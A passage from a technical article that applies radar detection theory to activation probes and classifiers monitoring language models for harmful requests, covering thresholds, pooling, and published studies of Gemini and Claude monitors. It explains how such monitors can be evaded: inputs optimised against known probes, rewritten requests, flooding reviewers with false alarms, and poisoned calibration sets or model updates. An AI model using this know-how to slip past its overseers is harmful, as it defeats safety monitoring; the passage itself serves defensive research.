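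Lee and colleagues tested their penalised probes for hallucination on held-out examples from the same datasets, where the main danger was an inaccurate covariance, so the probes' better results are not evidence against the worst-case theory. To test the theory properly, a researcher would have to measure how far the signal moves between several known kinds of harmful text, use those movements to choose λ or a separate variance for each direction, and then try the probe on a kind of harmful text not used in that choice.

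## Setting a threshold for rare harm in changing traffic

Harmful requests are so rare that a monitor usually needs a stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate far below the 1% used in most of the examples so far. The right threshold also depends on the surrounding harmless text, which changes from one conversation to the next. Radar engineers solved part of this problem by computing a new threshold for every measurement, but developers of language-model monitors mostly choose one threshold in advance.

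### Detection at strict thresholds

A detector with an SNR of 4 has an AUROC of 0.998. Suppose it screens 10 million messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 100,000 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 10,000 | 82 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 61% | 1,000 | 61 | 6% |

Moving from the first row to the last removes 99% of the false flags but loses about a third of the detections, and most flags are still wrong. To find 82 of the 100 harmful messages and have half of all flags be correct, the operator needs a false-alarm rate of about 8 in a million, which takes an SNR of 5.2 with Gaussian scores.

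The AUROC hardly reflects performance at such strict thresholds, because false-alarm rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of the range over which it averages detection rates. If a detector found nothing at false-alarm rates below 0.1% but was otherwise unchanged, its AUROC would fall by at most 0.001.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured both quantities on 12 open models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3), each with a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version with the tendency to refuse removed. For each model, 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts were enough to find a direction that separated the two classes well. Removing refusal changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, so a model can represent harmful intent even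 when it no longer tends to refuse.

The study compared a difference-of-means direction with one fitted to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. It also tested four existing safety classifiers. ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are language models that take the text as input, while Latent Guard uses activations. The last column shows the Gaussian formula's prediction from the AUROC.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Gaussian prediction |
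|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, average of 12 models | 0.975 | 71% | 67% |
| Direction fitted for ranking, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 80% | 74% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30% | 44% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 58% | 55% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93% | 89% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% | 96% |

The first two rows differ by 0.007 in AUROC but by 9 percentage points in detection rate. The formula's estimate is within 6 points of the measured detection rate for every detector except ShieldGemma, which missed 70% of harmful prompts despite an AUROC of 0.94. Its scores for harmless prompts probably have a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian distribution. When the harmless prompts were the alarming-sounding ones in XSTest, it detected between 14% and 31% of harmful prompts, depending on their source.

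A change in the model can also cause a large drop in the detection rate that looks small in the AUROC. When Llorente-Saguer took the direction fitted on the base version of Gemma 3 and used it on the instruction-following version, the AUROC was 0.922 and the detection rate was 17.5%. A direction fitted on the instruction-following version had an AUROC of 0.979 and a detection rate of 75.1%.

These figures rest on 750 harmless test prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate means seven or eight prompts, and the sample is too small to estimate a 0.1% rate well. Even if a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.01% therefore takes at least 30,000 harmless prompts that resemble the real traffic.

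### Many scores in one conversation

Monitors that score every token have many chances to raise a false alarm. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% per conversation, the operator has to lower the rate per token to about 1 in 100,000, which raises the threshold from 2.3 to 4.3 standard deviations above the background average. The monitor then has only a 40% chance of detecting a target that appears in a single token with an SNR of 4. Because neighbouring tokens have similar scores, the actual false-alarm rate per conversation is lower than calculated here, but it still rises with the length of the conversation.

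Radar engineers recover some of this loss by sending several pulses at the same target and adding the echoes, which they call integration. The SNR grows with the square root of the number of echoes, as it does when a probe averages independent token scores. When the phases of the echoes are unknown, the engineers add powers instead of signed values and gain less. They know which echoes to add because they chose where to point the radar. A monitor needs a rule for pooling token scores, because nobody knows in advance which tokens express the harmful intent.

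Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens with independent scores, and a harmful request raises 50 consecutive scores by one standard deviation each. With 1% false alarms per conversation, four pooling rules give these results:

| Score for the conversation | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Average of all 1,000 tokens | 23% |
| Highest single token | 4% |
| Highest average over 10 consecutive tokens | over 50% |
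| Highest average over 50 consecutive tokens | over 99% |

Averaging all tokens dilutes the signal, and using only the highest token discards 49 of the 50 pieces of evidence. A single alarming word also triggers the highest-token rule more easily than any other. A word that scores 10 standard deviations above the background triggers it almost every time but raises a 50-token average by only 1.4 of that average's standard deviations. The last rule does best here partly because its window is exactly as long as the request, which an operator can't arrange in practice.

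He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, changed the pooling during training so that the probe would depend less on isolated technical terms. They started from the linear probe in Anthropic's classifiers, which gives its highest-scoring 16-token windows most of the weight in the training loss. Their version has two changes:

- It averages the eight highest windows into one score for the whole conversation, then computes the loss from that score.
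- It penalises uneven scores among the suspicious windows of harmless conversations. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well made detection worse, probably because a real request can be spread over several separate passages.

To measure the effect at strict thresholds, they used a "log-space" AUROC, which averages the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. On two sets of biology-related conversations, the averages were:

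| Pooling during training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest window, with learned token weights | 56.5% | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Anthropic's weighting of windows | 65.4% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Average of the top eight windows | 78.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| The same with the variance penalty | 82.2% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the improvement over strong earlier probes was 36%, although those probes already had an AUROC of 97.4%. The gains on chemistry were much smaller, and for Llama 3.1 the contribution of the variance penalty was well within the variation between training runs.

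He and colleagues attribute the gain to requiring several windows to support a detection. This can't be the whole explanation, because their windows overlap and advance one token at a time. A single high-scoring token therefore raises the scores of 16 windows, and the top eight can all contain that token. Some of the gain may come from computing the loss on one pooled score per conversation.

The probes still raise false alarms on harmless text that contains alarming words. The researchers tested 448 plainly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, that contained terms like the names of dangerous pathogens. AUROC fell for every probe and for a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Most of the probes also fired on players asking for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Long technical discussions remain difficult because they produce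 a steady series of high scores, which rules against isolated spikes cannot remove.

### Thresholds that follow the background

A fixed threshold gives a fixed false-alarm rate only while the background stays the same. The echoes a radar receives from empty sea may become ten times stronger when the wind rises. Finn and Johnson published a solution in 1968, which engineers call cell-averaging CFAR, for constant false-alarm rate. The radar divides the distances it covers into short intervals, or cells, and tests each cell in four steps:

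1. It measures the power of the echo in the cell under test.
2. It skips a few "guard cells" on either side, since a strong target can spill over into them.
3. It averages the power in N "reference cells" beyond the guard cells.
4. It multiplies this average by a constant α and reports a target if the power in the cell under test is higher.

The value of α follows from the distribution of the noise. The power of Gaussian radar noise has an exponential distribution, so noise with mean power μ exceeds a threshold T with probability e^(−T/μ). If μ were known, a false-alarm rate of P would require T = μ ln(1/P), or 9.2μ for P = 0.0001. The radar has only an estimate of μ, which is sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Averaging the false-alarm probability over all the estimates that N independent reference cells could produce gives

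P = (1 + α/N)^(−N)

and solving for α gives

α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

For 16 cells and P = 0.0001, α is about 12.5. The mean power μ has cancelled out, so the false-alarm rate stays the same however strong the background is. The threshold is about 35% higher than it would be if μ were known. Multiplying the 16-cell average by 9.2, the multiplier for a known μ, would produce about seven times as many false alarms as intended.

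The calculation assumes that the reference cells and the cell under test have the same background. This assumption fails at a clutter edge, for example where sea meets land. Suppose the land echoes are ten times as strong as the sea echoes, the cell under test is just inside the land, and half of its 16 reference cells lie over the sea. The average is then too low, which raises the false-alarm rate from 0.01% to 0.55%. If the cell under test is on the sea side instead, the land cells raise the threshold so much that the radar misses most targets.

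A second target among the reference cells has a similar masking effect. If one of the 16 cells contains an echo 100 times as strong as the background, the threshold rises about sevenfold. *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations* (Rohling, 1983) proposed sorting the reference cells by power and using one value from the sorted list instead of the average. A common choice is the twelfth of 16 values, three quarters of the way up the list. The thresholds below are in multiples of the mean background power, for a false-alarm rate of 0.0001.

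| | Typical threshold, clean reference cells | One cell with an echo 100 times the background |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 cells | 12.5 | 90 |
| Twelfth-lowest of 16 cells | 14.4 | 16.5 |

This method, called ordered-statistic CFAR, needs a slightly higher threshold in a clean background but can ignore up to four strong echoes. It doesn't solve the clutter-edge problem when the edge splits the window in half. In the sea-and-land example, its false-alarm rate is about 1%, higher than the plain average's. *CT-CFAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews other versions with similar compromises. A radar can average the two sides separately and use the larger result, which works better at clutter edges but makes masking worse, or use the smaller result, which reduces masking but works worse at clutter edges.

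CFAR also depends on the assumed shape of the noise distribution. In *Restoring CFAR Validity for Single-Channel IoT Sensor Streams*, Makovetskyi and Thomsen (2026) simulated sensors that each record one signal over time. With no neighbouring cells available, the reference cells are earlier stretches of the same signal. Each stretch's score is the sum of 128 squared measurements, so its distribution is nearly Gaussian instead of exponential. The standard multiplier then puts the threshold about 54 standard deviations above the average, too high for random noise to reach. The false alarms all come from electrical interference, and their rate, about 43 clusters per hour for each sensor, is unrelated to the rate the designer chose. The researchers' own detector first splits the signal into frequencies, which restores the exponential distribution. It had no false alarms in the simulation, though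 the researchers had not tuned the other detectors to the same conditions.

### Reference cells for a language model

A probe's score is signed and often close to Gaussian, so the radar multiplier would be wrong for it too. The natural substitute is a threshold equal to the average of the reference scores plus a multiple of their standard deviation. If the background's mean and standard deviation are known, a 0.01% false-alarm rate requires a multiple of 3.7. If both are estimated from 16 independent reference scores, the multiple rises to 5.0, and the detection rate for an SNR of 4 falls from 61% to about 25%. A monitor would therefore need hundreds of reference scores, and its threshold would still depend on the assumption that the tail is Gaussian.

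One option is to set the threshold using scores from earlier in the same conversation, much as the sensors use past measurements. The earlier text shares the current message's language, style and often its topic, so this could correct for a user who writes everything in pirate talk. But if a conversation is harmful from the beginning or escalates slowly, its earlier scores raise the threshold and mask the harm. A harmless change of subject, such as from cooking to computer security, would act as a clutter edge and cause a false alarm. Leaving a gap of guard tokens before the current message prevents a request from masking itself, but doesn't help when the harmful content extends further back than the gap.

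The operator can also set the threshold from other users' recent traffic, which doesn't need labels because harm is rare. In the example of 10 million messages, the score that 0.1% of all messages exceed is almost the same as the score that 0.1% of harmless ones exceed, because harmful messages make up less than 1% of those above it. This closely resembles Rohling's method, with millions of reference cells. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it stops working if the share of harmful messages approaches the chosen false-alarm rate.

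The operator could also choose a separate threshold for each topic or language. Suppose that, compared with other harmless text, harmless security questions score two standard deviations higher and harmful requests score four higher. A threshold set for 1% false alarms on the other harmless text flags 37% of the harmless security questions. Raising it until it flags only 1% of them lowers the detection rate for harmful requests from 95% to 37%. If most attackers ask about security, this stricter threshold applies where most of the harm is. It may then be better to accept more false alarms on security questions than to keep the same false-alarm rate for every topic, because flags are more likely to be correct where harm is more common.

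Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrate a single threshold on labelled examples. They count a false alarm if a safe conversation crosses the threshold at any step, so the number of tokens and the correlations between them are already part of the count. The operator picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe conversations in the calibration set, k is how many of them the monitor flags, and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 999 safe conversations and ε = 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine. For ε = 0.01%, the operator needs at least 9,999 safe conversations, none of which may trigger an alarm if there are no more than that.

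This rule keeps the false-alarm rate below ε on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still give a higher rate. A stricter version keeps the rate below ε with a chosen probability. To be 95% sure of a rate below 1%, the operator could allow only four flags among the 999 conversations instead of nine, based on an exact binomial calculation.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions with scores from separate language models instead of probes. On two collections of harmful exchanges, the false-alarm rates stayed within the chosen limits. The monitor detected nearly all the harmful responses with a scoring model trained for the task, but less than 80% with Llama Guard, which wasn't trained to judge unfinished conversations of this kind. Calibration controls the false alarms but can't improve the score. In one of their experiments, the false-alarm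 limits ranged from 5% to 50%, far above what a large service could tolerate.

The guarantee holds only while the traffic has the same distribution as the calibration conversations. Radar's method adapts when the background grows stronger or weaker but, unlike the guarantee, requires knowing the shape of the distribution. Recalibrating often on recent traffic would let the threshold adapt somewhat without that knowledge, although a new topic or writing style could still cause a burst of false alarms before the next update.

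### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed public account of these problems in a commercial system. They built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the user's input, not the model's answer, at a middle layer of the network. The researchers trained each design 100 times on about 3,200 examples, each time from a different random starting point, and kept the version that did best on validation data. They deliberately made all the test sets different from the training data.

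Length caused the largest failures. The long harmless prompts in the test averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, and the long attacks had a harmful request somewhere in similar code. Except where the table below says otherwise, the researchers trained the probes only on short prompts. The designs pool the tokens in different ways:

- An attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token. The weights add up to 1.
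- A MultiMax probe uses the same kind of network followed by several templates, and adds up the highest score that each template reaches anywhere in the prompt.
- A rolling attention probe computes the weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest.
- AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, tried about 2,500 further designs. The best one combines the highest and lowest values along the prompt.

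| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
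| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's best design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

As the pooling example predicts, rules that average over the whole prompt miss nearly all the long attacks, while rules that take a maximum detect them but flag harmless code too often. If scores were independent and Gaussian, a single-token threshold that flagged 1% of 1,000-token prompts would flag almost every 900,000-token prompt. The actual rate for MultiMax is much lower, but it rose to 82% for a version with 20 templates, each of which adds another chance of a high score. The ten-token windows are a workable compromise. Training on long prompts did slightly better still but cost 22 times as much.

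No design was best on every test. The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about security and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The second figure is very uncertain. Percentages in that column of their results move in steps of 1.6 points, which implies a test set of only about 61 conversations.

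The linear probes may be better than these results suggest. On 12 other classification tasks with the open model Gemma 2 9B, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while earlier researchers had reached 0.944 with logistic regression on the same tasks. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Poor settings could also explain part of the gap on short attacks, but not why an average misses 99% of long ones.

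The weighted error in the last column gives the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate. The researchers also chose each probe's threshold to minimise this error on validation data. The relative weight of a single missed attack and a single false alarm depends on the base rate. If one message in 100,000 were harmful, one missed attack would add as much to the weighted error as 10,000 false alarms, despite the tenfold weight on the false-alarm rate.

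The ranking of the classifiers also depends on this choice. In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a lower weighted error than any probe, although the paper states that one of its probes outperforms all the language models. When the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, the rolling attention probe had a lower error (0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) or Flash (1.32%). The probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, while the share of short attacks it missed rose from 8.6% to 16.7%.

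Even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% produces 20,000 false alarms in 10 million messages, which is a reason to use a probe together with a slower classifier. Suppose the detector with an SNR of 4 passes the highest-scoring 1% of messages to a second detector of the same quality, whose errors are independent. The second detector also flags 1% of the harmless messages it sees. Together they raise 1,000 false alarms and find 90 of the 100 harmful messages. One detector alone finds only 61 with the same number of false alarms. The benefit is smaller if both detectors make the same mistakes, as they might on a harmless question about malware.

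Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions on what to look for. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives two different figures, 8% and about 3%, for the share of prompts that go to Flash at the setting with the lowest error. The error bars are wide, and the researchers compared settings on the test data, so the best result is probably somewhat optimistic.

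The rolling attention probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with publicly known methods, compared with 8.7% for Flash and 70.5% for the linear probe that averages all tokens. But it missed 42.5% of requests that a language model had rewritten specifically to avoid detection, while Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

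## Jamming, imitation signals and monitors under attack

An opponent can attack a matched filter by masking the signal with noise, which engineers call noise jamming, or by imitating the signal, which they call deception jamming. A defence against one may not work against the other.

### Noise and copies

Noise jamming raises the background noise. Suppose a detector has an SNR of 4 and a threshold that gives 1% false alarms, so it finds 95% of targets. A jammer then doubles the standard deviation of the background scores. If the threshold stays the same, the false-alarm rate rises to 12% and the detection rate falls to 80%. If the radar raises its threshold to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, as CFAR does, the detection rate falls to 37%. An adaptive threshold prevents the extra false alarms by missing more targets, but it can't restore the lost SNR.

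Whitening can restore much of the SNR lost to jamming if the jamming lies along a single direction. Suppose the background is otherwise white, and let ρ be the cosine between that direction and the signal. The matched filter loses at most the part of the signal along the jamming direction, so the SNR never falls below √(1 − ρ²) times its original value, however strong the jammer is. With ρ = 0.5, an SNR of 4 falls to about 3.5 at worst.

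For a copy of the signal, ρ is 1 and the guarantee is zero, because a linear filter that blocks the copy also blocks the target. *Anti-jamming Method for SAR Using Joint Waveform Modulation and Azimuth Mismatched Filtering* (2023), a paper on imaging radar, notes that the matched filter cannot suppress coherent jamming, which stays in step with the radar's own signal.

A copy also needs far less power than noise to move the score equally far. If the template has N independent entries, each +1 or −1, a copy moves the score √N times as far as noise of the same power, just as an aligned change to an image has more effect than a random one of the same size. The copy therefore needs only 1/N of the power to match the noise, and engineers call this factor of N the processing gain.

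For a radar pulse, N is roughly the pulse's duration times its bandwidth. A pulse that lasts 100 microseconds and covers 10 MHz has a time–bandwidth product of 1,000, so a copy of it has a 30-decibel advantage over unmatched noise of the same power.

*Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes how jammers came to exploit this gain. Radars began to combine pulses coherently in the 1970s, but jammers could not yet copy the pulses accurately enough to benefit. In the 1990s, digital memories made nearly perfect replay possible. A false echo only has to be strong enough to cross the threshold, even if it is weaker than the real one, so one jammer can produce many. Many false targets clutter the display and can overload the radar's computers, even if the operators know that most of the targets are false.

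### Public and secret codes in satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver is also a matched filter. Each GPS satellite's standard civil signal repeats its own published sequence of 1,023 symbols, and the receiver measures its distance from the satellite by finding the time shift at which its own copy of the sequence best matches the incoming signal. The processing gain is again about 30 decibels. Because the sequences are public, anyone can carry out an attack called spoofing, in which they generate a signal that receives the full gain and causes the receiver to calculate a false position or time.

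Secrecy removes most of that gain. An attacker who guessed 1,023 symbols at random would typically produce a sequence with a correlation of only 0.03 with the true one, which corresponds to a thousandth of the power. The imitation would work no better than noise. Inside GNSS's *Signal Authentication* lists GPS's military codes and Galileo's Public Regulated Service among the encrypted signals designed to prevent spoofing or unauthorised access. Ordinary civil receivers can't use the same approach directly, because a key stored in billions of devices would not stay secret.

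After a wave of interest in the subject in 2011, Wesson, Shepard and Humphreys, in *Straight Talk on Anti-Spoofing*, discussed four defences for civil users:

- adding short stretches of secret code to the public signal;
- signing the navigation data digitally;
- comparing the encrypted military signal as recorded by two receivers;
- looking for traces of the genuine signal underneath the false one.

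They called any kind of anti-spoofing "a tough sell". Psiaki and Humphreys later wrote in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* that commercial receivers completely lacked such defences.

Europe's Galileo system now signs its data. Its authentication service became operational on July 24, 2025, and *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (European GNSS Service Centre, 2026) reports that since December 2025 all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph that uses it. The European Space Agency says that many receivers need only new software to use the service. It lets a receiver recognise data that did not come from Galileo, but it doesn't prevent spoofing or jamming. The signature covers the data but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance, so a genuine message that someone records and rebroadcasts can still mislead the receiver.

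A second service is meant to close this gap by encrypting the ranging code itself on one of Galileo's signals. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that a server will provide the code sequences encrypted with keys that the first service releases later. A receiver can record the incoming signal, wait for the key, and then correlate the recording with the true code. Users therefore don't have the template while the signal arrives, and they don't need to store a long-term secret. Galileo began internal tests on its satellites on December 3, 2025 and aimed to encrypt the signal on all but three of them within 2026. In July 2026 the European GNSS Service Centre still described the service as a future development.

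### Changing waveforms and imperfect copies

A radar transmits the signal it later looks for, so it can change that signal as often as needed. Many jammers replay an earlier pulse. If the radar varies its pulses in a secret way, the replayed pulse no longer matches the current template. Calatrava and colleagues point out that random variation raises the sidelobes, the weaker responses on either side of a true peak, and these can hide small targets. A regular pattern of variation avoids much of this, but a jammer may detect the pattern.

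Radars can also compare the echoes picked up by several receivers in different places. A false echo timed to look real at one receiver will usually look wrong at another.

A copy may also give itself away by its imperfections. In 2006, Greco, Gini and colleagues, in *Radar Detection and Classification of Jamming Signals*, studied jammers that store only the phase of the radar's signal, rounded to a small number of levels. Rounding adds spurious tones at other frequencies. The ordinary matched filter ignores them, because it responds only to the frequency of the target, so it can't distinguish the copy from an echo. But the tones turn the whole copy away from the template. If they all reach the detector, the angle depends on the number of bits used to store the phase:

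| Bits | Cosine with the template | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | 26° |
| 3 | 0.974 | 13° |
| 4 | 0.994 | 6° |
| 8 | 0.99997 | 0.4° |

Greco and colleagues therefore apply a cosine-type test after a whitened matched filter. When the filter detects a signal, the test classifies it as a target if the angle is small and as a jammer if the angle is large. In their simulations with 2-bit copies and 32 samples, the test almost always classified strong signals correctly.

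Weak signals are harder to test because noise also adds an angle. If the noise in 32 samples has as much total energy as the signal, the squared cosine averages about 0.5 for a target and 0.4 for a 2-bit copy, and random variation makes the difference harder to detect. With a signal 100 times as strong, the averages are 0.99 and 0.80. The test also becomes less useful as copies improve, since the radar's own errors can easily hide an angle of 0.4°.

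### What carries over to activation monitors

Most deception jammers try to push a detector's score above the threshold, but someone who wants help with a weapon needs to keep the monitor's score below it. The arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed, and knowing the template is just as decisive. Inputs or models optimised against a known probe can lower its score. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), which reads concealed knowledge from activations, limits its safety claim to models not trained to evade the readout.

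Keeping a probe's weights secret makes it harder to attack, because in 4,096 dimensions a random change typically moves the score only 1/64 as far as a change of the same length aligned with the weights. But the weights are harder to keep secret than a random code, because they follow from the fitting data. Two probes for the same kind of harm, fitted to similar data, may have similar weights. If the cosine between them is 0.5, a change aligned with one has half as much effect on the other. The fitting data therefore need protection as well as the weights.

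An attacker can also set off false alarms deliberately to overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose the monitor that screens 10 million messages flags 1,000 harmless ones and 61 harmful ones, and the operator has just enough reviewers to read them all. If someone sends 9,000 more harmless messages that set off the monitor, the reviewers can read only about a tenth of the flags and will find about 6 of the 61 harmful messages, even though the detector is as sensitive as before. If the operator instead raises the threshold until the number of flags is manageable, the harmful messages may fall below it, just as a target's echo can fall below a CFAR threshold that noise jamming has raised.

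A radar's best defence is to choose its own signal, but the operator of a monitor can't make people phrase harmful requests in a secret code. The operator can change the template, for example by fitting probes to different layers and switching between them, which makes any one template less useful to an attacker. But all the probes depend on the model representing the same harm, so anything that weakens that representation weakens them all.

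Unlike a jammer, an attacker still needs the model to interpret the request correctly and give a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two kinds of disguise lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one kind and 32.3% with the other. They consider the gap between the two disguises worrying because it suggests that others could lower accuracy even less.

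### Independent sensors in Anthropic's system

Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Some attacks succeeded because the request and the answer each looked harmless alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. They then put a smaller language model in front of it, and finally replaced that smaller model with a linear probe.

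Outsiders tested each system by attacking it, for rewards of up to $35,000. They had to find a single strategy that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a strategy that gets answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Production queries refused | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
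|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The clearest result is the fall in cost. The refusal rate also stayed low, at 0.05% of 10 million queries, so there were at most 5,000 false refusals.

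The evidence that the last system is the hardest to attack is weaker. If it had been as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The counts don't distinguish it from the two systems in between. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns, making the comparison less exact.

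No one found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. This is encouraging, but the paid attackers had also found no strategy against the previous system that drew answers to all eight questions with a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

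The design resembles a radar with several receivers, because the probe reads Claude's activations while the classifier reads the text. If two detectors each have an SNR of d and their errors have a correlation of r, the average of their scores has an SNR of

d√(2/(1 + r))

For d = 3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this gives:

| | SNR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 3.0 | 46% |
| Two, with error correlation 0.9 | 3.1 | 50% |
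| Two, with error correlation 0.5 | 3.5 | 65% |
| Two, with independent errors | 4.2 | 88% |

Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of a probe and two language-model classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack campaigns. The better classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the other classifier's, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the better classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers used the test data to choose the weights for combining scores, but this probably made little difference, since equal weights did almost as well.

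By itself, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching the better classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The attacks came from a fixed collection, and presumably none was designed to evade this probe. The low correlation may not hold under an attack that hides the harm from both detectors at once. A staged design also misses any attack that its first stage doesn't escalate.

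During development, they also found that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks. No improvement to a template would have prevented this.

### When the monitored model changes

Updating a language model can shift its activations, so a probe fitted to the old version may no longer match them. Radar doesn't usually have this problem, because a target doesn't normally change when the radar's owner installs an update.

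In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, changed the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new activations. Storing a model's weights with fewer bits lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes related to refusal were the least. For the harmfulness probes, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

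The signal had usually moved rather than disappeared, since new probes fitted to the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same texts through both versions of a model and learning to map the new activations onto the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to make such repairs unnecessary. Relative representations describe an activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples. If an update rotates all the activations together, the similarities stay the same. Ordinary probes lost about 8–10 points of AUROC when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, while probes using relative representations lost at most 1.2 points on Qwen2.5 7B. Because the models differ in size, these figures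 don't measure the benefit directly.

The threshold may be wrong even if the AUROC is unchanged. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for 1% false alarms and kept them fixed through 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean 1.5 million false alarms on 10 million harmless messages. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and every probe would have passed Duan's criteria.

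An equal shift in all the scores would have this effect. If the scores are Gaussian, an increase of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. Shire and Kim found that the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores accounted for the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, including 17 of the 22 in which the rate had changed substantially.

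The operator can fix this by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and setting a new threshold from their scores. This brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

But the stored prompts then need protection. When high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the set, matching the intended false-alarm rate, the new threshold let more than 98% of harmful prompts through. An attacker who controls the update itself is harder to guard against. In some runs, they could reduce detection of one category of harm without changing the overall AUROC or the estimated false-alarm rate enough to raise suspicion. Testing the monitor on a small set of labelled harmful prompts from every category revealed the change, so an operator should keep such a set and repeat the test after each update.

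### Training a model against a probe

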